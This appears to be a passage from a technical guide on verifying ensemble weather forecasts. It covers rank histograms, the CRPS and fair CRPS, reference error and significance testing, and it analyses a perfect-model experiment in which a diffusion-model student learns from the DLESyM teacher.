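A rank histogram tests calibration without reducing it to one number. For each case, the researcher sorts the members from lowest to highest and notes where the truth falls among them. With ten members, there are eleven possible places, including below the lowest member and above the highest. Over many cases, if the ensemble is calibrated, the truth should fall in each place about 9% of the time, and therefore outside the ensemble's range about 18% of the time. If several members tie with the truth, as can happen with rainfall on a dry day, the researcher picks one of the tied places at random.

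A U-shaped histogram is usually taken to mean that the truth falls outside the ensemble too often because the spread is too small. A dome suggests that the spread is too large, and a slope suggests that the forecasts are biased. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that these interpretations can be wrong. A U can also come from an ensemble that has enough spread but runs too warm in some weather patterns and too cold in others. If such cases are mixed with others in which the spread is too large, the U and the dome can cancel and produce a flat histogram.

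A flat histogram says nothing about accuracy either. Probabilistic climatology should produce one, although it ignores today's weather completely.

The histogram also needs many independent cases. With 50 members and 400 independent dates, each of the 51 places should get about eight cases, but chance typically changes that number by about three. Merging the places in groups of three leaves 17 bars of about 24 cases each, which are much easier to interpret.

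### CRPS

The CRPS grades accuracy and spread together. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be no higher than z. Once the outcome y is known, the ideal F would be zero below y and one from y upwards. The CRPS is the squared difference between the two, added up over all values of z:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is one if y ≤ z and zero otherwise. For an ensemble, this is the same as

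CRPS = (1/M) Σ_m |x_m − y| − (1/2M²) Σ_m Σ_k |x_m − x_k|.

The first term is the average distance between the members and the truth. The second is half the average distance between members, which gives some credit for spread. The score has the same units as the forecast. With one member, the second term disappears and the CRPS becomes the mean absolute error, as *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) notes.

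The CRPS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Many plausible scores lack this property. Leutbecher's example is the absolute difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, again coded as one or zero. If an event has a true probability of 0.4, forecasting 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.48, but ruling the event out gives a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.40. With squared differences, forecasting 0.4 gives 0.24 and ruling the event out gives 0.40.

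Scoring only the extreme cases can make even a proper score misleading. Leutbecher describes two forecasts of a quantity with mean zero and standard deviation one. Over 10,000 trials, the calibrated forecast has an average CRPS of 0.56, while the other, which is always four standard deviations too high, averages 3.53 (lower is better). Among the ten highest outcomes, however, the second forecast would score much better. This mistake is tempting in a perfect-model experiment because the researcher can identify the nature run's worst storms exactly. One solution is to keep every case and give extra weight to the part of the CRPS integral above a chosen threshold.

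The calibrated example shows where the expected value comes from. The difference between a member and the truth has a standard deviation of 80√2, and the mean size of a Gaussian error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The first term is therefore 160/√π, or about 90. Two members are as far apart as a member and the truth, so the second term is half of that for a very large ensemble, and the expected CRPS is

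80/√π ≈ 45.

By comparison, the mean absolute error is 64 for the ensemble mean used as a single forecast and 90 for a random member.

The CRPS changes little when the spread is wrong. If the spread in this example were 40, the expected score for a very large ensemble would rise only from 45 to 49, and a spread of 160 would raise it to 52. A model with an RMSE of 74 and half the correct spread would score about as well as a calibrated model with an RMSE of 80. The researcher should therefore report the RMSE and the spread-skill ratio next to the CRPS, to show whether a difference in score comes from the error or the spread.

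In *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, Leutbecher and Haiden diagnose changes in the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) more exactly by approximating it from the error variance of the ensemble mean, the ratio of spread to error and the bias. When an upgrade to ECMWF's model worsened the CRPS for tropical temperatures at 250 hPa by several percent, they used this method to attribute 86% of the change to bias, although the bias had changed by less than 0.1 K.

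They also found that tuning a biased ensemble to minimise the CRPS makes it too wide. In the running example, with a constant bias of 40, a spread of about 90 would score best. Removing the bias later would leave the ensemble wider than the 80 it needs. This can happen when a model forecasts another model's atmosphere, but not in an identical-twin experiment with unbiased starting states.

### The fair CRPS

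A small ensemble gets a worse CRPS than a large one from the same model. The double sum includes each member's distance from itself, which is zero, and this makes the second term too small. The fair CRPS leaves those zeros out of the average:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ_m |x_m − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ_m Σ_k |x_m − x_k|.

The corrected score estimates what the same forecasting method would score with infinitely many members. For a calibrated ensemble, the uncorrected score is 1 + 1/M times as large, where M is the number of members, so ten members score about 50 in the example instead of 45. Leutbecher (2017) derived this factor in *Ensemble size* and checked it with a 200-member ECMWF ensemble on 92 dates in the summer of 2016. The results matched it closely, with 50 members scoring about 2% worse than an infinite ensemble would and 200 members about 0.5% worse. Extremes need more members; in a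 Gaussian simulation, the score for the 98th percentile was 7% worse with 50 members than with infinitely many.

The correction also matters when all the ensembles are the same size, because the uncorrected score is best when the spread is too small. With ten members, an ensemble with a spread of 66 gets a slightly better uncorrected score (49.2) than the calibrated one with a spread of 80 (49.7). With four members, the best-scoring spread is only 50. A researcher who used the uncorrected score to tune perturbations on a small ensemble would make them too weak. The fair CRPS is lowest at a spread of 80 for any ensemble with at least two members.

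Small ensembles are therefore adequate for many comparisons if the researcher uses the fair score. Leutbecher suggests that two to four members may be enough for standard tests, and that the saved computing time could go to more start dates. A later ECMWF article reports a study that used ensembles of two to eight members to predict how a change would affect the full-sized ensemble's score.

The fair CRPS assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution. Adding and subtracting the same perturbation, as in some of the breeding methods described earlier, breaks this assumption because the paired members are unusually far apart. In the running example, ten members in five such pairs would have a fair CRPS of about 43 instead of 45, which is nearly 5% too good. A single pair would score 26. Leutbecher warned in 2017 that ECMWF's ensemble did not fully meet this assumption.

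A related difficulty is that the fair CRPS formula does not allow for starting several members from the same state. *GenCast* (2023), which describes Google DeepMind's machine-learned ensemble model, uses the uncorrected CRPS because the limited set of perturbed analyses would have required starting several members from each.

Training models on the fair CRPS creates another problem. If every member but one matches the truth exactly, the last member can take any value without affecting the score. For example, if one of two members is exact and the other is wrong by 100, both terms of the score are 50, and subtracting them gives a perfect score of zero. ECMWF's *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) avoids this with an "almost fair" mixture of the fair and standard versions. The problem is negligible for evaluation over hundreds of dates, since ensembles almost never match the truth so closely.

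### Why analyses and observations are weaker references

All these scores assume that y is the truth. In tests on real weather, y is an analysis or an observation with an error of its own. If the forecast has an error of size f, the reference an error of size a and the correlation between them is c, then

measured RMSE = √(f² + a² − 2caf).

Suppose the true RMSE is 30 for the forecast (f) and 20 for the analysis (a). If their errors are unrelated, the measured RMSE is 36, so the forecast looks worse than it is. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the measured RMSE is about 18, and the forecast looks much better than it is. Such correlations are common at short lead times, because an analysis builds on the same model's earlier forecast. At the extreme, a forecast scored against the analysis it started from has no measured error at lead time zero, which Geer calls "unsatisfactory and incorrect".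 Several days ahead, the problem is usually small. If f is 80 and the errors are unrelated, an analysis error of 20 raises the measured RMSE only to 82.

Reference errors also affect calibration. An ensemble with a spread of 20 and a true error of 20 is calibrated, but observations with an independent error of 20 would raise its measured error to 28 and lower the ratio of spread to error to 0.71. Leutbecher suggests adding random noise with the same statistics as the observation error to every member before scoring. This correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the observation error. Scoring against a nature run doesn't require it, because the truth is known exactly.

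Many centres produce an ensemble of analyses. In *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015) proposed scoring a forecast against one randomly chosen member of that ensemble, as a partial substitute for the truth in real forecasting. A simple case shows why adding noise to the reference can help, although it seems odd.

Suppose a short forecast has a true error of 25, and assimilating observations reduces this to an analysis error of 15. If the assimilation is optimal, its correction is uncorrelated with the remaining error, so the squares of the two add up to the square of the forecast error (25² = 20² + 15²). The forecast therefore differs from the analysis by only 20, and scoring it against the analysis understates its error by a fifth. A perturbed analysis contains an additional random departure of 15, so the forecast's distance from it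 is √(20² + 15²) = 25, the same as its distance from the truth.

The result requires four conditions:

- The analysis must be optimal, so that no simple adjustment using the forecast could improve it.
- The spread of the analysis ensemble must equal the error of its mean.
- The ensemble must be large. With N members, the squared error of the mean exceeds the average squared departure from it by a factor of (N + 1)/(N − 1), or 1.22 for ten.
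- The forecast must be the ensemble-mean short forecast that went into that same analysis.

Bowler and colleagues accept that no real system is likely to meet all of these conditions exactly. They tested the idea in what was in effect a very small perfect-model experiment, using a chaotic one-variable equation, x_next = 3.7x(1 − x). One run served as the truth, and 400 members assimilated imperfect observations of it for 200,000 cycles. When the assimilation used the correct size for the forecast error, about 0.049, scores against perturbed analyses matched those against the truth. Scores against unperturbed analyses were too low at every setting they tried.

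The same experiment shows how a poor reference can lead to poor decisions. The researchers varied the forecast error that the assimilation assumed. Forecasts scored best against the truth when this value was about 0.036, but they scored best against perturbed analyses at 0.030 and against unperturbed analyses at 0.026. Assuming a smaller forecast error gives the forecast more weight in the assimilation, which pulls the analysis towards the forecast and makes the two agree more closely even if neither is closer to the truth.

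A month of Met Office forecasts of 500 hPa height was scored against perturbed analyses and against observations, with the observation scores corrected for observation error. Outside the tropics, the two sets of scores agreed well up to 36 hours ahead. At longer lead times, the perturbed analyses gave larger errors. Perturbing the observations does not help, because their errors are already unrelated to the forecast's, and more noise only raises the measured error further.

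### Scoring several places at once

Researchers usually calculate RMSE, spread and CRPS at each place separately and then average the results. An ensemble can therefore score well even if it has the wrong correlations between places. Suppose the outcomes at two places each have a standard deviation of 80 and a correlation of 0.8. Their average has a standard deviation of 76. Shuffling the members independently at each place would leave every local score unchanged but reduce the spread of the average to 57. A forecast of total rainfall over a river basin based on the shuffled members would be overconfident.

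The energy score extends the CRPS to many places by treating a whole map as one point in a space with many dimensions:

energy score = (1/M) Σ_m ‖x_m − y‖ − (1/2M²) Σ_m Σ_k ‖x_m − x_k‖,

where ‖·‖ is the root of the summed squared differences over all places. In principle it detects every kind of error in the joint distribution. In practice, the size of the local errors tends to dominate it, and wrong relationships between places make little difference.

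The variogram score looks directly at differences between pairs of places:

variogram score = Σ_i Σ_j (|y_i − y_j|^p − average over members of |x_i − x_j|^p)².

The exponent p is often 0.5. In the two-place example, the true difference between the places has a standard deviation of 51, but after shuffling, the difference in the ensemble members has a standard deviation of 113, so the score gets much worse. The score can't detect an error that is the same at every place, because such an error leaves all the differences unchanged, so researchers should use it together with the CRPS.

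Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found a case in which CRPS and the variogram score give opposite results. They trained a diffusion model, which generates forecasts by gradually turning random noise into a plausible outcome, to predict weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast. They expressed each score as skill, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's score to that of a climatological ensemble. CRPS skill was positive and variogram skill was negative at every lead time from two to twelve weeks. The worst pair of gauges was Atlantic City and the Battery in New York, where real sea levels have a correlation of 0.98.

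The short ocean record might have been to blame, so Howard and Barnes turned to Lorenz '96, where they could generate as much data as they liked. They used 40 variables in a ring, governed by

dx_i/dt = (x_(i+1) − x_(i−2)) x_(i−1) − x_i + 8.

One time unit corresponds to about five days of real weather. After the discarded spin-up, the saved run had 650,000 steps, with 20 steps per time unit. The first 250,000 were used for training and the next 100,000 for validation, and 500 start dates were drawn from the rest. Gaps of 100 steps separated the three parts. Diffusion models trained on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years all had less variogram skill than CRPS skill at five days. At ten days, more training data continued to improve the CRPS, but variogram skill stayed near zero.

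Howard and Barnes then compared three kinds of ensemble at a lead time of one unit, using the same 500 start dates. The dynamical ensemble used the true equations with random perturbations to the starting state. The deterministic emulator was a neural network of the same design as the diffusion model, but it produced only one forecast per starting state, so it needed the same kind of perturbations. The diffusion model produced its own spread. Because an ensemble's spread alone can change its score, they searched for the perturbation size that gave the dynamical ensemble the same average spread as the diffusion model, which was 0.158 times the climatological standard deviation. They also ran a version with very small perturbations of 0.01.

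| Ensemble | Variogram skill divided by CRPS skill |
|---|---|
| Dynamical, perturbations of 0.01 | 1.02 |
| Dynamical, spread matched to the diffusion model | 0.91 |
| Diffusion model | 0.75 |
| Deterministic emulator, both perturbation sizes | 0.42 to 0.58 |

Howard and Barnes conclude that the weakness belongs to learned emulators and not to ensemble forecasting in general. The gap between 0.91 and 0.75 suggests that the diffusion model handles relationships between places worse than its spread alone would explain. The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The dynamical ensemble had the exact equations, and its perturbations surrounded the true state with no separate starting error. With tiny perturbations, it should be almost perfect by either score, so a ratio near one is expected. The two scores also measure error on different scales, and even a calibrated ensemble need not have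 a ratio of exactly one.

A dynamical model with slightly wrong equations would be a better control, because it would show whether model error of any kind lowers the ratio or only error that comes from learning.

The experiment is good evidence that forecasts with a respectable CRPS can still be poor joint forecasts. How often this happens in full weather models needs testing on a realistic nature run, because Lorenz '96 is too simple to show it. Its 40 variables all represent the same quantity on a uniform ring, so it has no mountains, storms or balance between wind and pressure for an emulator to learn. The networks were also small and predicted the target time in a single step, whereas many machine-learned weather models take steps of a few hours.

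### Telling a real difference from chance

Two models' average scores always differ a little, and the researcher has to judge whether the difference would survive on other start dates. As noted earlier, running both models from the same dates makes this much easier. The researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each date and tests whether the average difference, d, is distinguishable from zero:

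z = d / (k × s/√n).

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, n is the number of dates, and k is a factor that accounts for correlation between dates and equals one if they are independent. With a large sample, a value of z beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 95% level.

Geer tested this procedure on 1,885 ECMWF forecasts, started twice a day over two and a half years. One experiment removed a satellite instrument, leaving six of the same kind. This raised the five-day error of the 500 hPa height by only 0.18 m. The differences had a standard deviation of about 1.8 m, but the sample was large enough to make the result clearly significant. Another experiment changed only the order in which the computer added some numbers, which has no scientific meaning. Over single months of 60 forecasts, this change appeared to make the forecasts anything from 0.4 m better to 0.7 m worse. Removing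 the instrument seemed harmless or helpful in 9 of 31 such months.

Start dates close together provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the same weather pattern can make several forecasts in a row easy or hard. If the correlation between differences on successive dates is r and dies away by the same factor with each further date, the equivalent number of independent dates is

n × (1 − r)/(1 + r).

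If scores from successive start dates have a correlation of 0.5, 400 start dates are equivalent to about 133 independent ones. The uncertainty is then √3, or about 1.7, times as large as it would be if all 400 scores were independent.

The relevant correlation is between successive paired differences, which is often much lower than the correlation between successive scores. In Geer's five-day forecasts, RMSEs 24 hours apart had a correlation of 0.6, but the differences between experiments had a correlation of only 0.07. For such forecasts, Geer recommends a k of 1.07 with daily starts and 1.22 with two starts a day, and advises against estimating k from a small sample.

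Forecasts of long averages need more caution because their target periods can overlap. Martin and colleagues used over 400 start dates for each lead time, spaced two days apart for the daily forecasts, four for the weekly averages and eight for the four-week averages. Successive weekly targets therefore share three of their seven days, and successive four-week targets share 20 of 28. A block bootstrap handles this overlap better than a formula based on neighbouring dates. The researcher draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until the sample is as long as the original, then recalculates the score difference. After perhaps 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence range. The blocks must be long enough to span most of the correlation between dates, or the range will be too narrow.

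Many grid points do not make up for few dates. Geer found that five-day errors in the 500 hPa height form smooth patches at least 1,000 km across, so neighbouring points have largely the same error. It is safest to average the score over a region first and then treat each date as one case.

A map of significance can also show differences that arose by chance. A global grid with 1° spacing has about 65,000 points. If two models were equally good and the researcher tested every point at the 95% level, about 3,200 points would look significant on average. Because errors at neighbouring points are similar, these points would tend to cluster, and a reader could easily mistake the clusters for a real regional advantage.

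Testing many scores, lead times and model versions also raises the chance of a false positive. Geer estimated that the usual hemispheric scores amount to about four independent tests per experiment, far fewer than the number of curves on a typical plot. With two experiments, the chance of at least one false positive is 34%. Several consecutive lead times with the same sign add little evidence, because in the medium range a chance advantage tends to persist across four or five days of lead time.

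Researchers can limit the problem by choosing one main score, region and lead time before they look at the results. If they find something unexpected in another score, region or lead time, they can test it again on unused years of the nature run, whereas forecasters of real weather may have to wait for new observations.

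## A complete experiment followed step by step

The perfect-model experiment that Martin and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in October 2026 combines most of these choices. They wanted to build a machine-learned model that predicts the weather weeks ahead in a single step. Most weather models reach a four-week forecast by predicting a few hours at a time and feeding each result back in, so errors build up. A single-step model avoids this buildup, but training it requires many more examples than the roughly 40 years of reanalysis data can supply.

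Martin and colleagues therefore had one model, the teacher, simulate thousands of years of weather, and trained another, the student, on the results. They used a further simulation by the teacher as the nature run and had both models forecast it from the same imperfect initial states. The teacher's forecasts formed an identical-twin experiment, with no model error. The student's forecasts could have model error because it had learned the simulated atmosphere from examples.

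### The teacher, the student and the simulated data

The teacher is DLESyM, the Deep Learning Earth System Model, in which one neural network for the atmosphere and another for the ocean influence each other. The atmosphere advances in six-hour steps on a grid with a spacing of about 0.9°, or 100 km, according to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of machine-learned climate models. The version Martin and colleagues used predicts only nine quantities, including Z500, temperature near the ground and sea surface temperature, the only ocean variable.

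DLESyM's developers trained it only to minimise its error over 24 hours, but it can simulate 1,000 years without drifting or becoming too smooth, as Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation*. That makes it a plausible source of a nature run. Eos' *Machine learning simulates 1000 years of climate* notes that other machine-learned models forecast real weather more accurately up to about 15 days ahead. This does not matter in a perfect-model experiment, because the teacher forecasts its own atmosphere.

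To produce the training data, Martin and colleagues started 200 simulations from ERA5 states between 2008 and 2016 and ran each for 90 years. This took four hours on 96 graphics processors. About 14% of the runs became unstable. They discarded these runs and the first two years of each remaining run, which left about 15,000 simulated years. They assigned three-quarters of the simulations, or about 11,000 years, to training and withheld the rest.

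Splitting by simulation works especially well here because DLESyM calculates its own sea temperatures, so the withheld runs have their own El Niños.

Each simulation used one of four separately trained versions of DLESyM, chosen at random. The student learned from a mixture of all four, but a single version produced the nature run, which may have put the student at a slight disadvantage. The teacher's forecasts must have used the same version as the nature run, since they matched it exactly when they started from the true state. If the four versions have slightly different climates, the student's forecasts would be slightly biased. Any such bias was probably small, because Martin and colleagues found that bias correction did not help in this experiment.

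The student is a diffusion model with 149 million adjustable parameters. During training, the researchers added random noise to the weather that followed a given state, and the network learned to remove it. To make a forecast, the student starts from pure noise and removes it in 18 stages, guided by the date and the average weather on each of the previous four days. Starting from different noise gives a different forecast. All the student's ensembles had 32 members.

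Martin and colleagues trained a separate student for each of three lead times and tested each on about 400 start dates:

| Lead time | What the models predicted | Six-hour steps the teacher needed | Simulated years covered by the start dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Average of day 7 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 4 weeks | Average of days 25–31 | 126 | 4.4 |
| 12 weeks | Average of days 70–98 | 392 | 8.7 |

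The student covers the whole interval in one step, but each forecast takes at least 18 passes through its network. Computing time therefore falls by a smaller factor than the number of steps.

The amount of training data strongly affected forecast skill. A four-week student trained on only 40 simulated years, about the length of the ERA5 record, began to overfit after about a million training examples, improving on its training data while getting worse on withheld data. By then it had trained on each day in those 40 years about 70 times. The student trained on 11,000 years used each day only two or three times and showed no sign of overfitting. Its CRPS for near-surface temperature was 14% lower than that of the 40-year student. This difference is much larger than its final lead over probabilistic climatology, so a student with 40 years of data would have scored clearly worse than that baseline.

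In informal early tests, Martin and colleagues tried a student that predicted the probabilities of five temperature categories, but it learned very little from the same 11,000 years. Such a network matches climatology before any training by giving each category a probability of one-fifth. The researchers think the signal remaining four weeks ahead was too weak to guide its training. More data did help a much simpler linear model, whose errors on withheld simulations fell steadily as the training data grew to at least 1,000 years.

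### Setting the starting error

If the forecasts had started from exact states, the teacher would automatically have been the most accurate model. Martin and colleagues wanted it to be about as accurate as a real forecast, so they raised the starting error until the teacher's RMSE for Z500 seven days ahead matched that of ECMWF's main single forecast. That RMSE was 521 m²/s² in *WeatherBench 2*, a set of standard tests by Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023). The required starting error was 65 m²/s², equivalent to 6.6 m in the height of the 500 hPa surface.

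Martin and colleagues acknowledge that real analyses are probably more accurate than that, because ECMWF's RMSE six hours into a forecast is only 22. They say the larger error compensates for the slower growth of errors in machine-learned models. With a starting error of 22 and the same growth rate, the teacher's error after seven days would have been about 176, a third of ECMWF's.

The doubling time T follows from the errors at two moments, a time t apart:

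T = t / log₂(later error / earlier error).

For the teacher, this gives 7 / log₂(521/65), or about 2.3 days. For ECMWF, where 6.75 days separate the two values, it gives 6.75 / log₂(521/22), or about 1.5 days. If each error grows at its constant average rate, the two forecasts agree only on day seven:

| Lead time | Implied error of the teacher (m²/s²) | Implied error of ECMWF's forecast (m²/s²) |
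|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 70 | 22 |
| 1 day | 88 | 31 |
| 3 days | 159 | 80 |
| 5 days | 287 | 204 |
| 7 days | 521 | 521 |

The values between the first and last rows are rough, because real error growth slows as errors become large. Added noise can also shrink before it grows, which would make the teacher's average rate misleading for the first day or two. Even so, the simulated forecasts are clearly too inaccurate during the first week. After day seven they are probably too accurate for a while, because their errors keep growing more slowly than those of real forecasts.

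ECMWF's six-hour error of 22 is uncertain. Rasp and colleagues scored ECMWF's forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses, which tends to understate the error at short lead times, and they advise against reading too much into such early scores. If the true six-hour error were 40, the doubling time would be 1.8 days. The doubling time would match the teacher's only if the true error were about 70, more than three times the measured value. The difference in growth rates is therefore probably real, although it may be smaller than the raw difference.

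Martin and colleagues used a single fraction to set the errors of all the atmospheric variables but checked the result only for Z500 at one lead time, so errors in temperature or humidity may be too large or too small. The noise also had the same typical size everywhere, although Z500 varies much less from day to day in the tropics than at higher latitudes. An error of 65 therefore obscures more of the tropical weather.

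For the longer forecasts, the most important starting error may be the one in sea surface temperature. By four weeks, most of the information in the atmosphere's starting state has disappeared, whatever its exact error was, and much of the remaining predictability comes from the slowly changing ocean. Martin and colleagues set the sea surface temperature error to 0.1 K without tuning it against any real forecast. A larger error would probably have reduced both models' skill at four and twelve weeks.

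### How each model produced its spread

Martin and colleagues controlled the teacher's spread through the size of the further perturbations that they added to each imperfect state.

They controlled the student's spread with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. For a random 10% of the training examples, they replaced the recent weather with zeros, so the network also learned to generate plausible weather for the time of year without knowing the current state. At each stage of a forecast, it then makes two estimates of how to remove the noise, one using the recent weather and one ignoring it, and the program combines them:

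combined estimate = estimate without recent weather + w × (estimate with it − estimate without it).

The guidance strength w sets how closely the forecast follows the starting state. In effect, the student draws its forecasts from a distribution proportional to

p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w),

where x is the future weather, c the recent weather, p(x|c) the forecast distribution given the recent weather and p(x) the climatological distribution. With w = 0, the student ignores the recent weather and samples its learned climatology. With w = 1, it gives its ordinary forecast.

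A one-variable example shows what happens at other values. Suppose temperature departures from normal follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 100. Knowing the recent weather allows a best prediction μ, which varies from date to date with a standard deviation of 80, and leaves an uncertainty of 60. For a very large ensemble, the formula then gives:

| Guidance strength w | Ensemble mean | Spread | RMSE of ensemble mean | Spread-skill ratio |
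|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.74μ | 73 | 64 | 1.14 |
| 1 | μ | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22μ | 47 | 63 | 0.75 |

Guidance changes the ensemble mean as well as the spread. Setting w below one moves the mean towards normal conditions, and setting it above one exaggerates every predicted departure from them. Perturbing the starting state mainly changes the spread. A ratio of one is not enough to choose w, because the climatological forecast in the top row also has a ratio of one.

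The student behaved in much the same way when Martin and colleagues varied its guidance for Z500 seven days ahead. Its spread was close to that of climatology at w = 0 and fell steadily as w increased. The RMSE rose when w exceeded 1. The CRPS was best at w = 1, the ordinary forecast, where the spread-skill ratio was also about one. The researchers say they should have tried more values between 0.5 and 1 to find the exact optimum.

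They then used w = 1 for the four-week and twelve-week forecasts as well. The test is weak evidence that this setting is best there, because it covered a different variable at a lead time when the weather is much more predictable.

### Seven days ahead

Only the teacher made perfect forecasts from exact starting states. The student's forecasts had errors because it receives daily averages, which omit some detail, and has learned only an approximation of the simulated atmosphere.

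With imperfect starting states, the teacher's error rose from zero to a level typical of real forecasts, while the RMSE of the student's ensemble mean rose by only 25 m²/s². At moderate guidance strengths, the student became more accurate than the teacher.

Martin and colleagues attribute this robustness to the student's probabilistic design, which lets it cover many possible outcomes. That is probably part of the explanation. Another part is that independent errors add as squares, so a new source of error has little effect on a forecast that is already uncertain. For example, if the student's RMSE was 400 when given exact states, an additional independent error of about 144 would raise it only to 425. The student also receives four days of imperfect data, whose errors partly cancel.

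The size of the starting error determined which model was more accurate. The teacher is more accurate than the student when the starting error is zero and less accurate when it is 65, so the two are equally accurate at some value in between. ECMWF's measured error of 22 lies in that range. With that starting error, the teacher's seven-day error would be about a third as large as with a starting error of 65, and the teacher might well have been more accurate than the student. Repeating the test with several starting errors would show where the ranking changes, and the models are fast enough to make this easy.

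Martin and colleagues report that the teacher's ensembles had too little spread at every perturbation size tested, whereas the student was well calibrated at a guidance strength of about one. The teacher's lack of spread more likely reflects the range of sizes they tried than an inability to produce a calibrated ensemble.

In this design, the right perturbation size is known in advance. If the perturbations come from the same noise generator as the starting error and have the same typical size, the spread should roughly match the error. With 32 members, the uncorrected spread-skill ratio should be about 0.98.

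A teacher ensemble with perturbations of about 65 should therefore have been close to calibrated. Since every ensemble had too little spread, the perturbations probably never reached that size, though the paper's text does not give their sizes. The perturbations might also have differed from the starting error in some other way, but the paper describes no such difference.

Another clue is that increasing the perturbations did not meaningfully reduce the teacher's RMSE. By contrast, Rasp and colleagues found that the mean of ECMWF's real ensemble forecasts becomes more accurate than the single forecast after about two days for pressure and temperature. A teacher ensemble with large enough perturbations should therefore have gained some accuracy from averaging by day seven.

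If the perturbations were too small, the seven-day comparison was between the mean of a full student ensemble and something close to a single teacher forecast. Some of the student's lead would then come from averaging rather than from better modelling of the weather. Martin and colleagues suggest that the teacher could gain the same benefit by representing model uncertainty, for example by combining several trained versions. But the teacher has no model error in this experiment, so it needs to represent only the error in its starting state. Hamill and colleagues' identical-twin experiment showed that perturbing the starting state can provide enough spread. Running the teacher with perturbations of 65 would settle whether small perturbations explain part of the student's lead.

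The researchers also perturbed the teacher's forecasts around exact starting states, and the RMSE of its ensemble mean rose smoothly with perturbation size. As in the earlier one-variable example, an ensemble centred on the truth provides no information about calibration.

### Four and twelve weeks ahead

At the longer lead times, Martin and colleagues tested only imperfect starting states and concentrated on near-surface temperature. They give the following CRPS values in kelvin, where the tropics extend to 30° latitude:

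| Lead time and region | Teacher | Student | Probabilistic climatology | Deterministic climatology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 weeks** | | | | |
| All land | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.70 |
| Extratropical land | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Tropical land | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| All ocean | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Extratropical ocean | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Tropical ocean | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
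| **12 weeks** | | | | |
| All land | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.11 |
| Extratropical land | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| Tropical land | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| All ocean | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Extratropical ocean | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Tropical ocean | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The scores are lower at twelve weeks because a four-week average varies less than a one-week average. Even the climatologies improve by about a third over land, although they use no information about the current weather.

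Whether the student looks successful over land depends on the baseline. Four weeks ahead, its score of 1.18 is 31% better than deterministic climatology but nearly 2% worse than probabilistic climatology. As with the teacher, almost all its apparent skill comes from giving a realistic range of temperatures. Martin and colleagues show both baselines and say that neither model improves much on probabilistic climatology in the global average.

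The student did better over the ocean. At four weeks ahead, it beat probabilistic climatology by about 6% over the whole ocean and by 14% over the tropical ocean, where sea temperatures change slowly and strongly influence the air above. If land covers 29% of the globe, the global gain calculated from the table is about 1.5% at four weeks and 1% at twelve. Rounding makes both figures uncertain by about two percentage points.

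Martin and colleagues also report that the student's global scores came within 3–7% of the teacher's. But the range of possible scores is narrow at these lead times. By the same calculation, probabilistic climatology comes within about 4% of the teacher's score at four weeks and about 11% at twelve.

A more informative measure is the share of the teacher's gain over climatology that the student also achieved. Over the tropical ocean, the teacher improved on probabilistic climatology by 0.04 K at both lead times. The student improved on it by 0.03 K at four weeks but only 0.01 K at twelve. It therefore captured most of the predictable signal at four weeks and perhaps a quarter at twelve, though rounding makes these fractions rough too. The teacher's scores may also understate the achievable skill, particularly if its perturbations were too small.

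Over extratropical land at four weeks, the teacher only matched probabilistic climatology, so almost nothing may have been predictable from these imperfect states. The student was 3% worse. It should have been able to tie by using only the date, which is one of its inputs. Martin and colleagues identify the northern continents and Antarctica as the main problem areas and leave the cause for later work.

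The noise in the starting states is one possible cause. The student trained on exact states, so it never learned to discount errors in its input and may treat some of the noise as real signal. If so, a guidance strength below one could help over land by pulling the forecasts towards climatology. Training on noisy states should also help. Testing the same student from exact starting states at four weeks would show how much of the loss comes from noise and how much from faults in the student.

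Ensemble size could also have affected these small differences. The student had 32 members, while probabilistic climatology had 20, one for each withheld year. With the uncorrected CRPS, a calibrated ensemble of 32 scores 3.1% worse than an infinitely large one, and an ensemble of 20 scores 5% worse. Size alone would give the student an advantage of about 1.8%, which is more than its estimated global gain at four weeks. Martin and colleagues mention the fair CRPS, which removes this effect, only in their tests on real weather, and write just "CRPS" for the perfect-model experiment.

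The two climatologies make it possible to check which score they used. Suppose temperatures on a given date follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Deterministic climatology is the mean of 20 years, so its expected score is

σ × √(1 + 1/20) × √(2/π) ≈ 0.818σ.

Probabilistic climatology has an expected fair CRPS of σ/√π, or 0.564σ. Its expected uncorrected CRPS is 5% higher, or 0.592σ. The deterministic score should therefore be 1.45 times the probabilistic score if the researchers used the fair CRPS, and 1.38 times if they used the uncorrected CRPS.

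In the table, the ratio is 1.70/1.16, or 1.47, for all land at four weeks, and it ranges from 1.42 to 1.47 across all twelve rows. The uncorrected score could give a ratio of 1.45 if temperatures were spread evenly over a fixed range, but weekly and monthly averages are unlikely to be distributed that way. Martin and colleagues therefore almost certainly used the fair CRPS for climatology, and presumably for the forecasts too. The student's small global lead does not seem to be an effect of ensemble size.

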